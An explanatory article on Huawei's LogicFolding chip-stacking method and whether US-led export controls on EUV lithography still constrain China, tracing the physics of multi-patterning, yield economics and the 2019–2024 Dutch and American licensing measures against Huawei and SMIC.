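# Huawei's LogicFolding and the US-led ban on EUV chipmaking machines for China

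## How chips are printed and what a ban on machines can do

LogicFolding is a chip design method that stacks circuits that normally lie flat. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and processors, announced it on 25 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei aims to use it to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, is targeting that process for 2028. Chipmakers usually reach such density with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The United States and the Netherlands have kept those machines out of China since 2019. Huawei says it can reach leading density without them, which raises the question of whether the ban would still work if it succeeds.

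The answer depends on what a chipmaker loses when it lacks the machine, and on what the governments behind the ban wanted from it.

### Wavelength and the limit of one exposure

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The machine that prints the patterns is essentially a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. Optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Other equipment etches the pattern into the material below and deposits new material on top, and the wafer returns to the printing machine for its next layer.

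Huawei designs chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. TSMC manufactures chips for most of the world's leading chip designers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that these factories use and is the only company that sells EUV machines.

How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

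smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one repeated line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 stands for everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. The older machines, which Chinese chipmakers have, use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Their best optics reach an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. These machines are called "immersion" machines because the light crosses a film of water between lens and wafer, without which the aperture could not exceed 1. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

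| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Half-pitch ASML specifies | Resulting pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV (newest) | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 16 nm |

The immersion machine is already close to its resolution limit. ASML specifies a resolution of 38 nm for its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, and in practice chipmakers assume a pitch of about 80 nm. An EUV machine has a quarter of the aperture but uses light with one-fourteenth the wavelength, so its resolution is about three and a half times finer.

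That gain was hard to achieve because most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* reports that the company spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years. This difficulty is why a ban on one firm's product can cut a whole country off from EUV. EUV prints only the most intricate layers of a chip, and DUV machines print the rest. A Chinese factory that has only DUV machines therefore lacks the right tool for perhaps ten or fifteen layers.

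### Getting finer lines from older machines

The formula limits only a single exposure, so chipmakers can get around it for those few layers by using several steps in a row. Engineers call this multi-patterning, and it comes in two forms.

The more obvious form splits one dense pattern between two masks. The machine prints half of the lines at a pitch of 80 nm, other equipment etches them, and a second exposure prints the rest in the gaps. The combined pattern has a pitch of 40 nm if the second set of lines lands exactly midway between the lines of the first.

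The other form, self-aligned patterning, avoids that second exposure. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm and coats them with a thin, even film. It then etches the film off all flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line. Finally it dissolves the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line and halves the pitch to 40 nm. If the factory repeats the cycle with these walls as the new lines, the pitch falls to 20 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes using this method on an immersion pattern with a 90 nm pitch to make the silicon ridges that modern transistors are built from. The ridges were 7 nm wide at the top.

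Older immersion machines can print finer lines with quadruple patterning than an ordinary EUV machine can in a single exposure. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren et al., 2026) puts the pitch limit at 20 nm for immersion with quadruple patterning, 26 nm for ordinary EUV and 16 nm for the newest kind of EUV. The ban therefore does not put the line widths of ordinary EUV physically beyond China's reach. However, these limits apply only to straight parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, and a factory has to cut them with further exposures, each of which must be accurately positioned.

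### The price of each added step

The clearest drawback of multiple patterning is the number of operations. An EUV layer takes one or two exposures, one deposition and one etch, according to The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2*. A quadruple-patterned layer with three sets of cuts can take 60 operations, according to a process specialist in Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. At the time, factories were still planning 7 nm production on immersion machines.

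Making chips without EUV also takes more masks. TSMC's 5 nm process was its first to use EUV on more than ten layers, and Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, estimated that it needed 75 to 80 masks where an immersion-only version might have needed more than 110. The second number is a guess, because TSMC never built that version. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) points out that a complete set of masks for one chip design can cost millions of dollars. SemiWiki noted that TSMC's paper claimed each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, while the speaker who presented it said more than three. Even at the lower figure, replacing ten EUV passes takes thirty immersion passes, so a factory without EUV needs at least twenty extra passes through a lithography machine.

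Each extra mask adds production time. Semiconductor Engineering reported that factories took 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. At that pace, the gap of at least thirty masks in Cutress's estimate would keep each wafer in the plant for another 30 to 45 days, and twenty extra passes would add 20 to 30. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV would save at least a month at 7 nm. ASML sells EUV machines, but the arithmetic roughly supports its claim. The effect on output is more serious. Cutress gives 300 wafers an hour for an immersion machine and 175 for an EUV machine. If a layer needs four immersion passes, the immersion machine finishes only 75 wafers an hour, so a factory with a fixed number of machines makes fewer chips.

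Each layer must also line up with the one below it. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* uses the term "overlay" for how accurately a machine does this. At advanced nodes the tolerance is a few nanometres, according to *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021). The immersion machine in the table places patterns to within 2.5 nm. That error is small for a line 40 nm wide, but it is a quarter of the width of the 10 nm lines that quadruple patterning produces. Self-aligned patterning protects the lines from this error but not the cuts. It can also leave the final lines unevenly spaced, which engineers call pitch walk, if the first printed lines are slightly too wide or too narrow. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes how this fault passes from the first step to the last.

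All of this affects the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. For example, if each layer took 60 operations and each operation left 99.9 per cent of the working chips intact, about 94 per cent of the chips would still work after one layer and 55 per cent after ten.

Yield also depends heavily on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. On early 5 nm test chips of 17.92 mm², TSMC reported an average yield of about 80 per cent. Cutress worked back to 1.271 defects per square centimetre and found that a phone processor of 100 mm² would yield only 32 per cent at the same rate. Both figures fit a standard formula, Murphy's model, in which A is the chip's area and D the density of defects:

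yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)²

At 600 mm², a plausible size for a large AI processor, the yield drops below 2 per cent. Real factories do better, since defect rates fall as a process matures and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Still, a process that is good enough for phone chips may produce too few working AI processors to be economical.

It is less certain that multi-patterning costs more per layer than EUV. ASML writes that EUV makes further shrinking more affordable, while Yang and colleagues rate the relative cost of immersion quadruple patterning as "medium" and that of EUV as "high". Both can be true if the price of the EUV machine makes up most of the cost of a single layer, while the savings from faster production and better yield appear only over a whole chip. Which effect is larger depends on the factory. China cannot choose EUV in any case, and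 its handicap is more likely to be lower yield and output than a higher cost per layer.

### Node names and transistor density

The name of a chip manufacturing generation, or node, once described a real dimension but is now a trade name, and nothing on a "7 nm" chip repeats every 7 nm. For TSMC's 7 nm process, SemiWiki lists a metal pitch of 40 nm and a gate pitch (the distance from one transistor's control electrode to the next) of 54 nm.

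Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better measure, but estimates of it depend on assumptions. Designers assemble logic from small ready-made blocks called standard cells. In TSMC's 7 nm process a cell is six metal lines high, or 240 nm, and its width is a multiple of the gate pitch. From these dimensions and an assumed mix of cells, SemiWiki calculated 101.85 MTr/mm². Cutress gives 96.27 for the same process. SemiWiki notes that actual cells have a gate pitch of 57 nm, and that change alone would lower its result to about 96.5. Two estimates for the same process can therefore differ by 6 per cent without either being wrong. Both figures also describe an ideal block of logic, whereas a finished chip includes memory and input-output circuits with different densities.

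Transistor density rises with the square of the shrinkage. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*, the company's newest machine prints features 1.7 times smaller, which allows 2.9 times as many transistors in the same area. Stacking two layers of circuits over the same patch of silicon also raises the count per square millimetre, even if no transistor gets smaller. Reports of Huawei's announcement blurred the difference between shrinking transistors and stacking them. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Huawei would make "1.4-nanometer chips" by 2031. The Dutch trade journalist van Gerven (2026), in *Huawei claims path to 1.4nm-class chips without leading-edge litho*, wrote more exactly of technology "equivalent to" that class. A chip could match a 1.4 nm process in transistors per square millimetre and still trail it in speed, power use or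 cost.

### Five things "effective" can mean

People who argue over whether the ban works often have different results in mind. At least five are worth keeping apart.

1. China lacks the machine. This is the easiest to check and the least informative, because it concerns the tool and leaves open what China makes without it.
2. China's chips are worse: slower, hungrier for power or less dense than those its rivals can buy. Laboratories can test this by opening and measuring finished chips.
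3. China's chips cost more to make. Yield is the main unknown, and factories guard it closely. A government willing to pay the difference can also make the extra cost matter less.
4. China makes fewer chips. SMIC's 7 nm output stayed in the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month instead of the hundreds of thousands originally planned, according to the analyst Gregory Allen, whom ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes. Allen credits the export controls as a whole, of which the EUV ban is one part.
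5. China stays years behind. Fortune put the distance between TSMC and the pairing of Huawei and SMIC at about five years in May 2026. Huawei's own timetable, 2031 against TSMC's 2028, would cut it to three.

If LogicFolding performs as Huawei says, China's chips will get better and the lag will shrink. But every folded chip uses at least two layers of silicon instead of one, so chips could also become scarcer and more expensive. The ban would then be failing by two of the five measures and working by the other three.

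Something similar happened in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China at the time. She later said in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024) that the phone showed "the export controls are working", because its chip was "years behind" what the United States had. Republican committee chairs had drawn the opposite conclusion. In a letter of 14 September 2023, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, they said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the failure of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, to write and enforce its rules. A month later the committee released another letter, which blamed the officials in charge but defended export controls themselves, and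 described SMIC as more advanced than any foundry then based in the United States.

Both sides had a reasonable case because they were making different comparisons. The lawmakers compared SMIC with factories in the United States. Raimondo compared SMIC's chip with the best chips that American companies design, and answered "Fair" when the interviewer objected that Taiwan makes them.

They also differed over the goal. One possible goal is a ceiling, a level of technology that China must not pass. Washington pressed its allies to set the threshold for controls on logic chips at 16/14 nm, and Fortune (2024) called the 7 nm chip "generations ahead of where the US hoped to halt China's advances". By that standard, the phone showed that the controls had clearly failed. The other possible goal is a lead over China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States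 must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That lead can last however far China advances, as long as TSMC advances as fast.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas rejects both yardsticks. Harithas argues that the controls are about artificial intelligence, so the right measure is computing power. The paper estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But Harithas doubts that even this ratio settles the matter, since China may only need enough processors in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. On this view, the controls were meant to make competing take so many chips that improvised solutions would collapse, not to be a perfect embargo, so the number of chips matters most.

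How long the ban has to hold is also disputed. According to ICLE's brief, a delay of two or three years is very valuable if decisive advances in AI come within that time, but if they take ten years, the same controls may mainly push China to build its own industry. Harithas also warned against assuming that this industry would follow the path from DUV to EUV machines, and expected China to look for ways around that path.

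## 2018 to 2022: how China was denied EUV machines

"The EUV ban" is the usual name for several measures that the Dutch and American governments took under different laws. Only a Dutch decision about an export licence kept the EUV machine itself out of China. The American measures cut Huawei off from US suppliers and then from TSMC, and later restricted SMIC and every other advanced chip factory in China. Officials gave different reasons for different measures.

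| Date | Government | Measure | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | United States | Huawei goes on the Entity List | Sales of US goods, software and technology to Huawei |
| 30 June 2019 | Netherlands | ASML's EUV export licence for China expires | Delivery of SMIC's EUV machine |
| 15 May and 17 August 2020 | United States | Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei | Chips for Huawei from foreign factories that use US equipment |
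| 18 December 2020 | United States | SMIC goes on the Entity List | Sales to SMIC of US items needed only for chips of 10 nm and below |
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Rules for China as a whole | Sales of AI processors to China, and US supplies and staff for its advanced chip factories |

### SMIC's order and the Dutch licence

In the spring of 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) gave the price as $120 million. The "first order" in the headline can only mean the first for EUV, because SMIC already had an agreement to buy DUV machines from ASML. A Nikkei report, reposted by a forum user in SemiWiki's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire*, put the cost at about €150 million with service contracts, more than SMIC's 2018 profit of $134 million. According to Nikkei, the order came shortly after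 Washington barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from using US technology. ASML said at the time that it would treat all its customers equally.

SMIC's order was small. TSMC had ordered eight of the machines, Samsung six and Intel three. Cutress puts an EUV machine's speed at 175 wafers an hour. At that rate, one machine running nonstop would finish about 12,600 wafers a month if each wafer had ten EUV layers. Real machines have downtime, and SMIC had no experience with the technology, so the order was probably more for learning to use EUV than for mass production.

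ASML needed a licence from the Dutch government to ship the machine because of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under this arrangement, some forty states, including the United States and the Netherlands but not China, keep a common list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The list includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which covers EUV. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, and in 2018 the Dutch government granted ASML a licence for a Chinese customer.

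Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what followed, based on interviews with people familiar with the effort. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules allowed them to require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from a third country if American components made up more than 25 per cent of the value. The Commerce Department audited ASML's machine, but it fell below the threshold, according to one of Reuters' sources. American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale during a visit to the Netherlands in June. When Rutte visited the White House on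 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, so the White House meeting came too late to affect it and can only have influenced its renewal. A public Dutch database showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, the period in which the government would normally consider one.

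The effect of the American pressure is harder to establish than the dates. Reuters wrote only that the pressure "appears to have worked", and the Dutch foreign ministry said only that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion. ASML disputed that Washington had caused the delay. In South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order*, from November 2019, a spokeswoman said the Dutch government was still processing a request for renewal and ASML could not ship until it decided. SMIC said the delivery was at the "paperwork" stage. These accounts are compatible, because an official who wants to please an ally without openly refusing a customer can leave an application unanswered. Given at least four rounds of talks and a personal appeal to the prime minister, the pressure probably made some difference.

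The ban on EUV therefore began when the Dutch government did not renew an export licence. This required no new law, and the government could have ended the ban by approving one application, but it never did. Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* reports that ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

American officials cited security in broad terms. Pompeo told reporters in The Hague that allies should not endanger "our shared security interest", without mentioning chip equipment. Reuters described the aim as keeping China from a machine needed to make the world's fastest microprocessors, which matter for both consumer electronics and weapons, and nobody in its account mentioned artificial intelligence.

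### Huawei on the Entity List

While the Dutch licence was running out, the United States acted against Huawei on different grounds. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, along with 68 of its non-US affiliates, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips.

The stated grounds for listing Huawei concerned Iran. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that made the listing, cited a 13-count indictment of Huawei in New York. Prosecutors accused the company of causing the export of American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence, and of conspiring to obstruct the office that enforces the sanctions. The bureau listed Huawei's affiliates because it expected the company to use them to get around the restriction. Officials may well have had other motives, since Washington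 was also campaigning against Huawei's network equipment, but their legal case did not depend on how advanced Huawei's chips were.

A supplier must obtain a licence before providing a listed company with any item "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. For Huawei, the department set a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

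The Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, sets out three ways an item can be subject to the regulations. Goods of American origin are subject to them wherever they are. Foreign goods are covered if they contain more than a certain share of controlled American content. Some foreign goods are also covered because they are the "direct product" of American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. In 2019 this third route applied only to items that the United States controlled for national security reasons and some military and space goods, and it also depended on the country of destination.

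A phone processor from TSMC normally met none of these conditions. TSMC made it in Taiwan, it contained little or no American material, and the direct product rule did not then cover that kind of item. So Huawei lost American suppliers but could still use the factory that made its best chips. A temporary licence also gave it some time to adjust, by allowing American companies to keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones until August 2020. Rural carriers in the United States needed that licence too, since up to a quarter of them used Huawei equipment.

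Huawei's phone shipments grew despite the listing. The company reported shipping 206 million smartphones in 2018 and 240 million in 2019, although new models lost Google's apps, which hurt sales outside China. In September 2019 it announced the Kirin 990 5G, a phone processor that TSMC made with its first process to use EUV. Huawei was therefore among the first companies to sell chips made with EUV, while no factory in China could have an EUV machine. The Dutch decision did not prevent this, because it applied to machines in China and TSMC's were in Taiwan.

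### One chip under the 2020 rules

The United States closed that route in two steps, on 15 May and 17 August 2020, by widening the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei. The widened rule covers, for example, a phone processor that HiSilicon designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, partly on American machines, for shipment to Huawei.

Before May 2020 TSMC needed no American licence, for the reasons above. From 15 May it had to ask three things about the chip.

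1. Is any equipment that is essential to making the chip itself the direct product of American technology or software in certain categories? The answer is yes for practically any advanced factory. The bureau later explained that "essential" includes any such equipment used at any stage of production, down to testing and quality control. One American-designed test machine would be enough.
2. Is the chip the direct product of technology or software that Huawei or a listed affiliate developed? Yes, because HiSilicon designed it.
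3. Does TSMC know that the chip is going to Huawei? Yes, because Huawei ordered it.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the chip is subject to American regulations, even though it has never been in the United States and may contain nothing American. TSMC then needs a licence, and the bureau applies a presumption of denial. The design can also be subject to the regulations if HiSilicon created it with controlled American design software.

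The rule allowed TSMC to ship chips without a licence until 14 September if it had started producing them before 15 May. Semiconductor Engineering reported that each mask layer takes 1 to 1.5 days, so a 5 nm chip with 80 masks spends 80 to 120 days in the factory. The four months were therefore about long enough to finish wafers that had just been started. One company asked for six months, which it said would match a more realistic production cycle. The bureau refused, noting that no other producer had asked for this.

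The May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a finished processor from another designer that used the same Taiwanese factory. Several public comments pointed to ways in which Huawei could go on buying, and in August the bureau dropped the condition about design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the rule to chips made on the same kind of equipment "no matter from whose design", if they go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or if Huawei is a party to the sale.

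| Chip made in Taiwan on US equipment | Before 15 May 2020 | From 15 May | From 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's design, sold to Huawei | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Another company's design, sold to Huawei | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Another company's design, with no link to Huawei | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Two of the bureau's replies to comments show that it was restricting Huawei itself rather than a particular level of technology. An industry association asked it to exempt older chips, such as 28 nm and 65 nm parts for radio circuits. The bureau answered that the government had considered a technological cut-off before the May rule but preferred to review every transaction. Another commenter suggested that if the goal was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, the United States should license American ones as substitutes. The bureau replied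 that American and foreign chips would face the same presumption of denial. It said the August changes were meant to limit Huawei's access to American technology for designing and producing goods abroad, and again did not cite AI as a reason.

In one concession that later proved important, the bureau would review applications case by case if the foreign-made items could support only telecoms equipment and devices below the 5G level, such as 4G.

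The rule applies to any plant outside the United States that uses the relevant equipment, and it covers transfers within a country as well as exports. A factory in Shanghai that makes chips for Huawei on American machines therefore needs a licence too. TSMC had strong reasons to comply, because it depends on American suppliers and sells mostly to American customers. A Chinese factory under pressure from its own government has different incentives, and the United States has fewer ways to inspect it.

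### Huawei without TSMC

TSMC complied at once. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in July 2020 that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. The last Kirin chip TSMC made for Huawei was the Kirin 9000, which it produced with EUV on its 5 nm process. Huawei launched the chip in the Mate 40 phone in October 2020 and from then on had only its stockpile.

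Huawei turned to the American company Qualcomm for processors for its new phones. Qualcomm obtained a licence to sell it 4G chips in November 2020, in line with the concession in the August rule. When Huawei launched its flagship P50 in July 2021, buyers could choose between a Qualcomm Snapdragon 888 and a stockpiled Kirin 9000, but neither version supported 5G. The Snapdragon was a 5 nm chip, so Huawei's immediate handicap was the lack of 5G more than the processor. Huawei had helped to develop 5G but could no longer offer it in its new phones, when it was already standard in expensive phones in China.

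Analysts estimate that Huawei's phone shipments fell to about 189 million in 2020 and roughly 35 million in 2021. The company's total revenue fell 28.6 per cent, from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021. Revenue at its consumer division, which sells the phones, fell by about half, from 482.9 billion yuan to 243.4 billion, and accounted for about 94 per cent of the decline in total revenue.

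Part of the fall in sales came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, which removed Honor's sales from its accounts. Huawei sold the brand because it could not supply it with components, so the rule was still the main cause of the fall, though partly an indirect one. The loss of Google's apps had also been reducing foreign sales since 2019.

These figures measure the effect of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. They are poor evidence about the EUV ban alone, because Huawei had prospered for more than a year after the Dutch licence expired. The American rule took away Huawei's access to EUV machines in Taiwan, and the Dutch decision meant that no factory in China could replace them. If only one of these measures had been in place, Huawei could still have had chips made with EUV, at least once SMIC had learned to use the machine.

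Huawei survived the rule. Its network business held up fairly well, and in 2021 it spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development, more than a fifth of its revenue. It kept its chip designers, and from then on had a strong reason to make a Chinese factory capable of making their designs.

### SMIC and the line at 10 nanometres

The United States put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", the policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and parts of the Chinese military industry. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) claimed "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips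 to support the military, but the Commerce Department did not publish that evidence.

The licensing policy for SMIC was much milder than the one for Huawei. The bureau would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, which it said included EUV technology, and would judge everything else case by case. One official called the policy a "forward-looking technology redline", telling reporters that SMIC was mostly making older kinds of chips but "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production at 10 nm and below.

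That red line had a weakness in the word "uniquely". A factory needs an EUV machine only for advanced chips, so EUV clearly falls under the presumption of denial. But most of the equipment in a 7 nm factory also works at 28 nm. Multi-patterning uses the same kinds of deposition and etching machines as older chips do, only more often. An American supplier could therefore truthfully say that an etching machine was not uniquely required for 7 nm, and apply for a case-by-case licence. The policy would have stopped a chipmaker that used EUV, as TSMC later did, but it was much less suited to stopping one that used multi-patterning, as TSMC had for its first 7 nm chips.

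The listing also did little to restrict ASML. If Reuters' source was right about the audit, ASML's EUV machine contained too little American content to bring it under US regulations, so the Dutch licence remained the main barrier. Older machines faced hardly any barrier. ASML (2021) disclosed that SMIC had ordered $1.2 billion of DUV lithography equipment in the twelve months to 2 March 2021, eight to ten times the reported price of the EUV machine it never received. The two companies had extended their purchase agreement on 1 February, six weeks after the listing.

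### October 2022: a policy for a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting individual companies to restricting China as a whole. The new rules covered both the chips China buys and the chips it makes.

To limit what China could buy, the bureau created a control on high-performance processors of the kind used for AI, and on computers that contain them. It extended the direct product method to these items, so a processor made in Taiwan with American technology needs a licence for any customer in China. The 2020 rule had applied only to Huawei. The bureau applied a similar rule to parts for supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power (100 million billion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A further rule covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity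 List, including several national supercomputing centres.

On the manufacturing side, the restrictions depended on what a factory in China makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in modern processors, at 16 or 14 nm and below;
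- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

A supplier needs a licence for any item subject to US regulations that it knows is going to such a factory. The bureau applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and decides case by case for those of foreign multinationals. This removed the weakness of the SMIC policy, because the restriction on an etching machine, for example, now depends on which factory receives it and not on whether it could also make older chips. The threshold also moved from 10 nm up to 16/14 nm, a level that SMIC had already reached, so the rule aimed to hold back existing production as well as prevent new advances.

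From 12 October the bureau also required American citizens, residents and companies to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were not American. It said that military-civil fusion makes it hard for a supplier to tell which chips will end up in weapons, so a rule that depends on knowing the final use would miss many of those chips.

These rules were also the first in the series to target AI explicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that they are meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to American interests, which it lists as military planning, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance. The rules reach beyond these military and repressive uses,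 because they require a licence for an advanced processor whoever in China buys it, with a presumption of refusal for most applicants. Officials were also open about wanting a broader advantage. At a briefing on 13 October, the bureau linked the rules to Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

Harithas's view that the controls are about AI fits the October 2022 rules well, but the EUV decision less well. The Dutch licence expired more than three years before any of these measures named AI as a target, and Huawei's listing rested on sanctions against Iran. Later officials gave the EUV ban a purpose that the officials who started it had not stated.

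The Commerce Department could stop American companies from equipping China's advanced factories, but the immersion machines those factories needed most came from ASML, and the Dutch government did not begin to restrict them until 2023.

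## 2022 to 2025: advanced chips made with older machines

SMIC was already making 7 nm chips on immersion machines when the Dutch government acted in 2023. It has since produced three versions of its 7 nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SMIC has said little about them publicly, so most of what is known comes from laboratories that bought products containing the chips and opened the chips.

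### From a Bitcoin miner to a phone

In the summer of 2022 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, examined the processor from a Bitcoin mining machine. It reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made the chip with 7 nm technology. The most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen until then was 14 nm.

Engineers already knew that 7 nm was possible without EUV, because TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips that way. They were less sure that SMIC could do it. When the US government put the company on the Entity List in 2020, an American official said SMIC would certainly need an American tool to reach 10 nm and below.

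The discovery did not refute that official. One follow-up, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, makes a stronger claim in its title than the evidence allows. Jason Abt wrote in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights' answers to common questions, that a finished chip does not reveal which tools made it. SMIC had also been buying Western equipment throughout. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which the US Congress set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, obtained licence records from two equipment makers. The two companies had applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024, and the Commerce Department approved 149. The committee thought the approved licences were very likely for less advanced equipment, but most such equipment also works in a 7 nm factory.

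Specialists also disputed whether the process deserved the name "7 nm". Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its gate pitch and main metal pitch were the same as those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins, the silicon ridges that transistors are built from, were further apart. TechInsights, however, found many similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process.

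Abt expected SMIC's output to be very limited, and a Bitcoin-mining chip was little evidence to the contrary. Such a chip is small and repeats one simple circuit many times, so it is relatively easy to make on a new process. TechInsights wrote only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with dense memory cells as well as logic.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro showed in August 2023 that SMIC could do much more. SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000s, with its N+2 process. The chip combined processor cores, graphics and memory, and SMIC produced enough of them for a flagship phone. Tom's Hardware later wrote that mass production of 7 nm chips without EUV surprised many. Debate then turned to how many such chips SMIC could make and at what cost.

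The chip was still less advanced than Huawei's 5 nm Kirin 9000 from 2020. Huawei then used N+2 for two more generations, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, and did not move to a better process until late 2025.

### The rules on immersion machines

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials informally agreed in Washington to restrict more chipmaking equipment, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. The governments then restricted ASML's immersion machines in stages.

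| Date | Government | What the rule covers | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i machines | All buyers in China |
| October 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i machines | Advanced factories in China |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and 1980i machines | All buyers in China, but the government can approve sales |
| December 2024 | United States | Software that adapts DUV machines for multi-patterning, and equipment that works for both old and new chips | Mainly companies on US lists |

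The newer immersion machines differ from the older ones mainly in overlay, which is how accurately they align patterns. The NXT:2100i places patterns to within 1.5 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980i, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The first Dutch rule therefore blocked sales of the most accurate machines but still allowed sales of the widely used NXT:1980i.

In 2018, Washington was frustrated that ASML's EUV machine contained too little American content for US law to apply. The American rule of October 2023 closed this gap. The South China Morning Post reported that the rule abolished the minimum for certain lithography systems, so any American content could bring such a machine under US regulations. But the licence requirement covered only sales to advanced factories, such as SMIC's 7 nm lines, so any other Chinese factory could still order an NXT:1980i.

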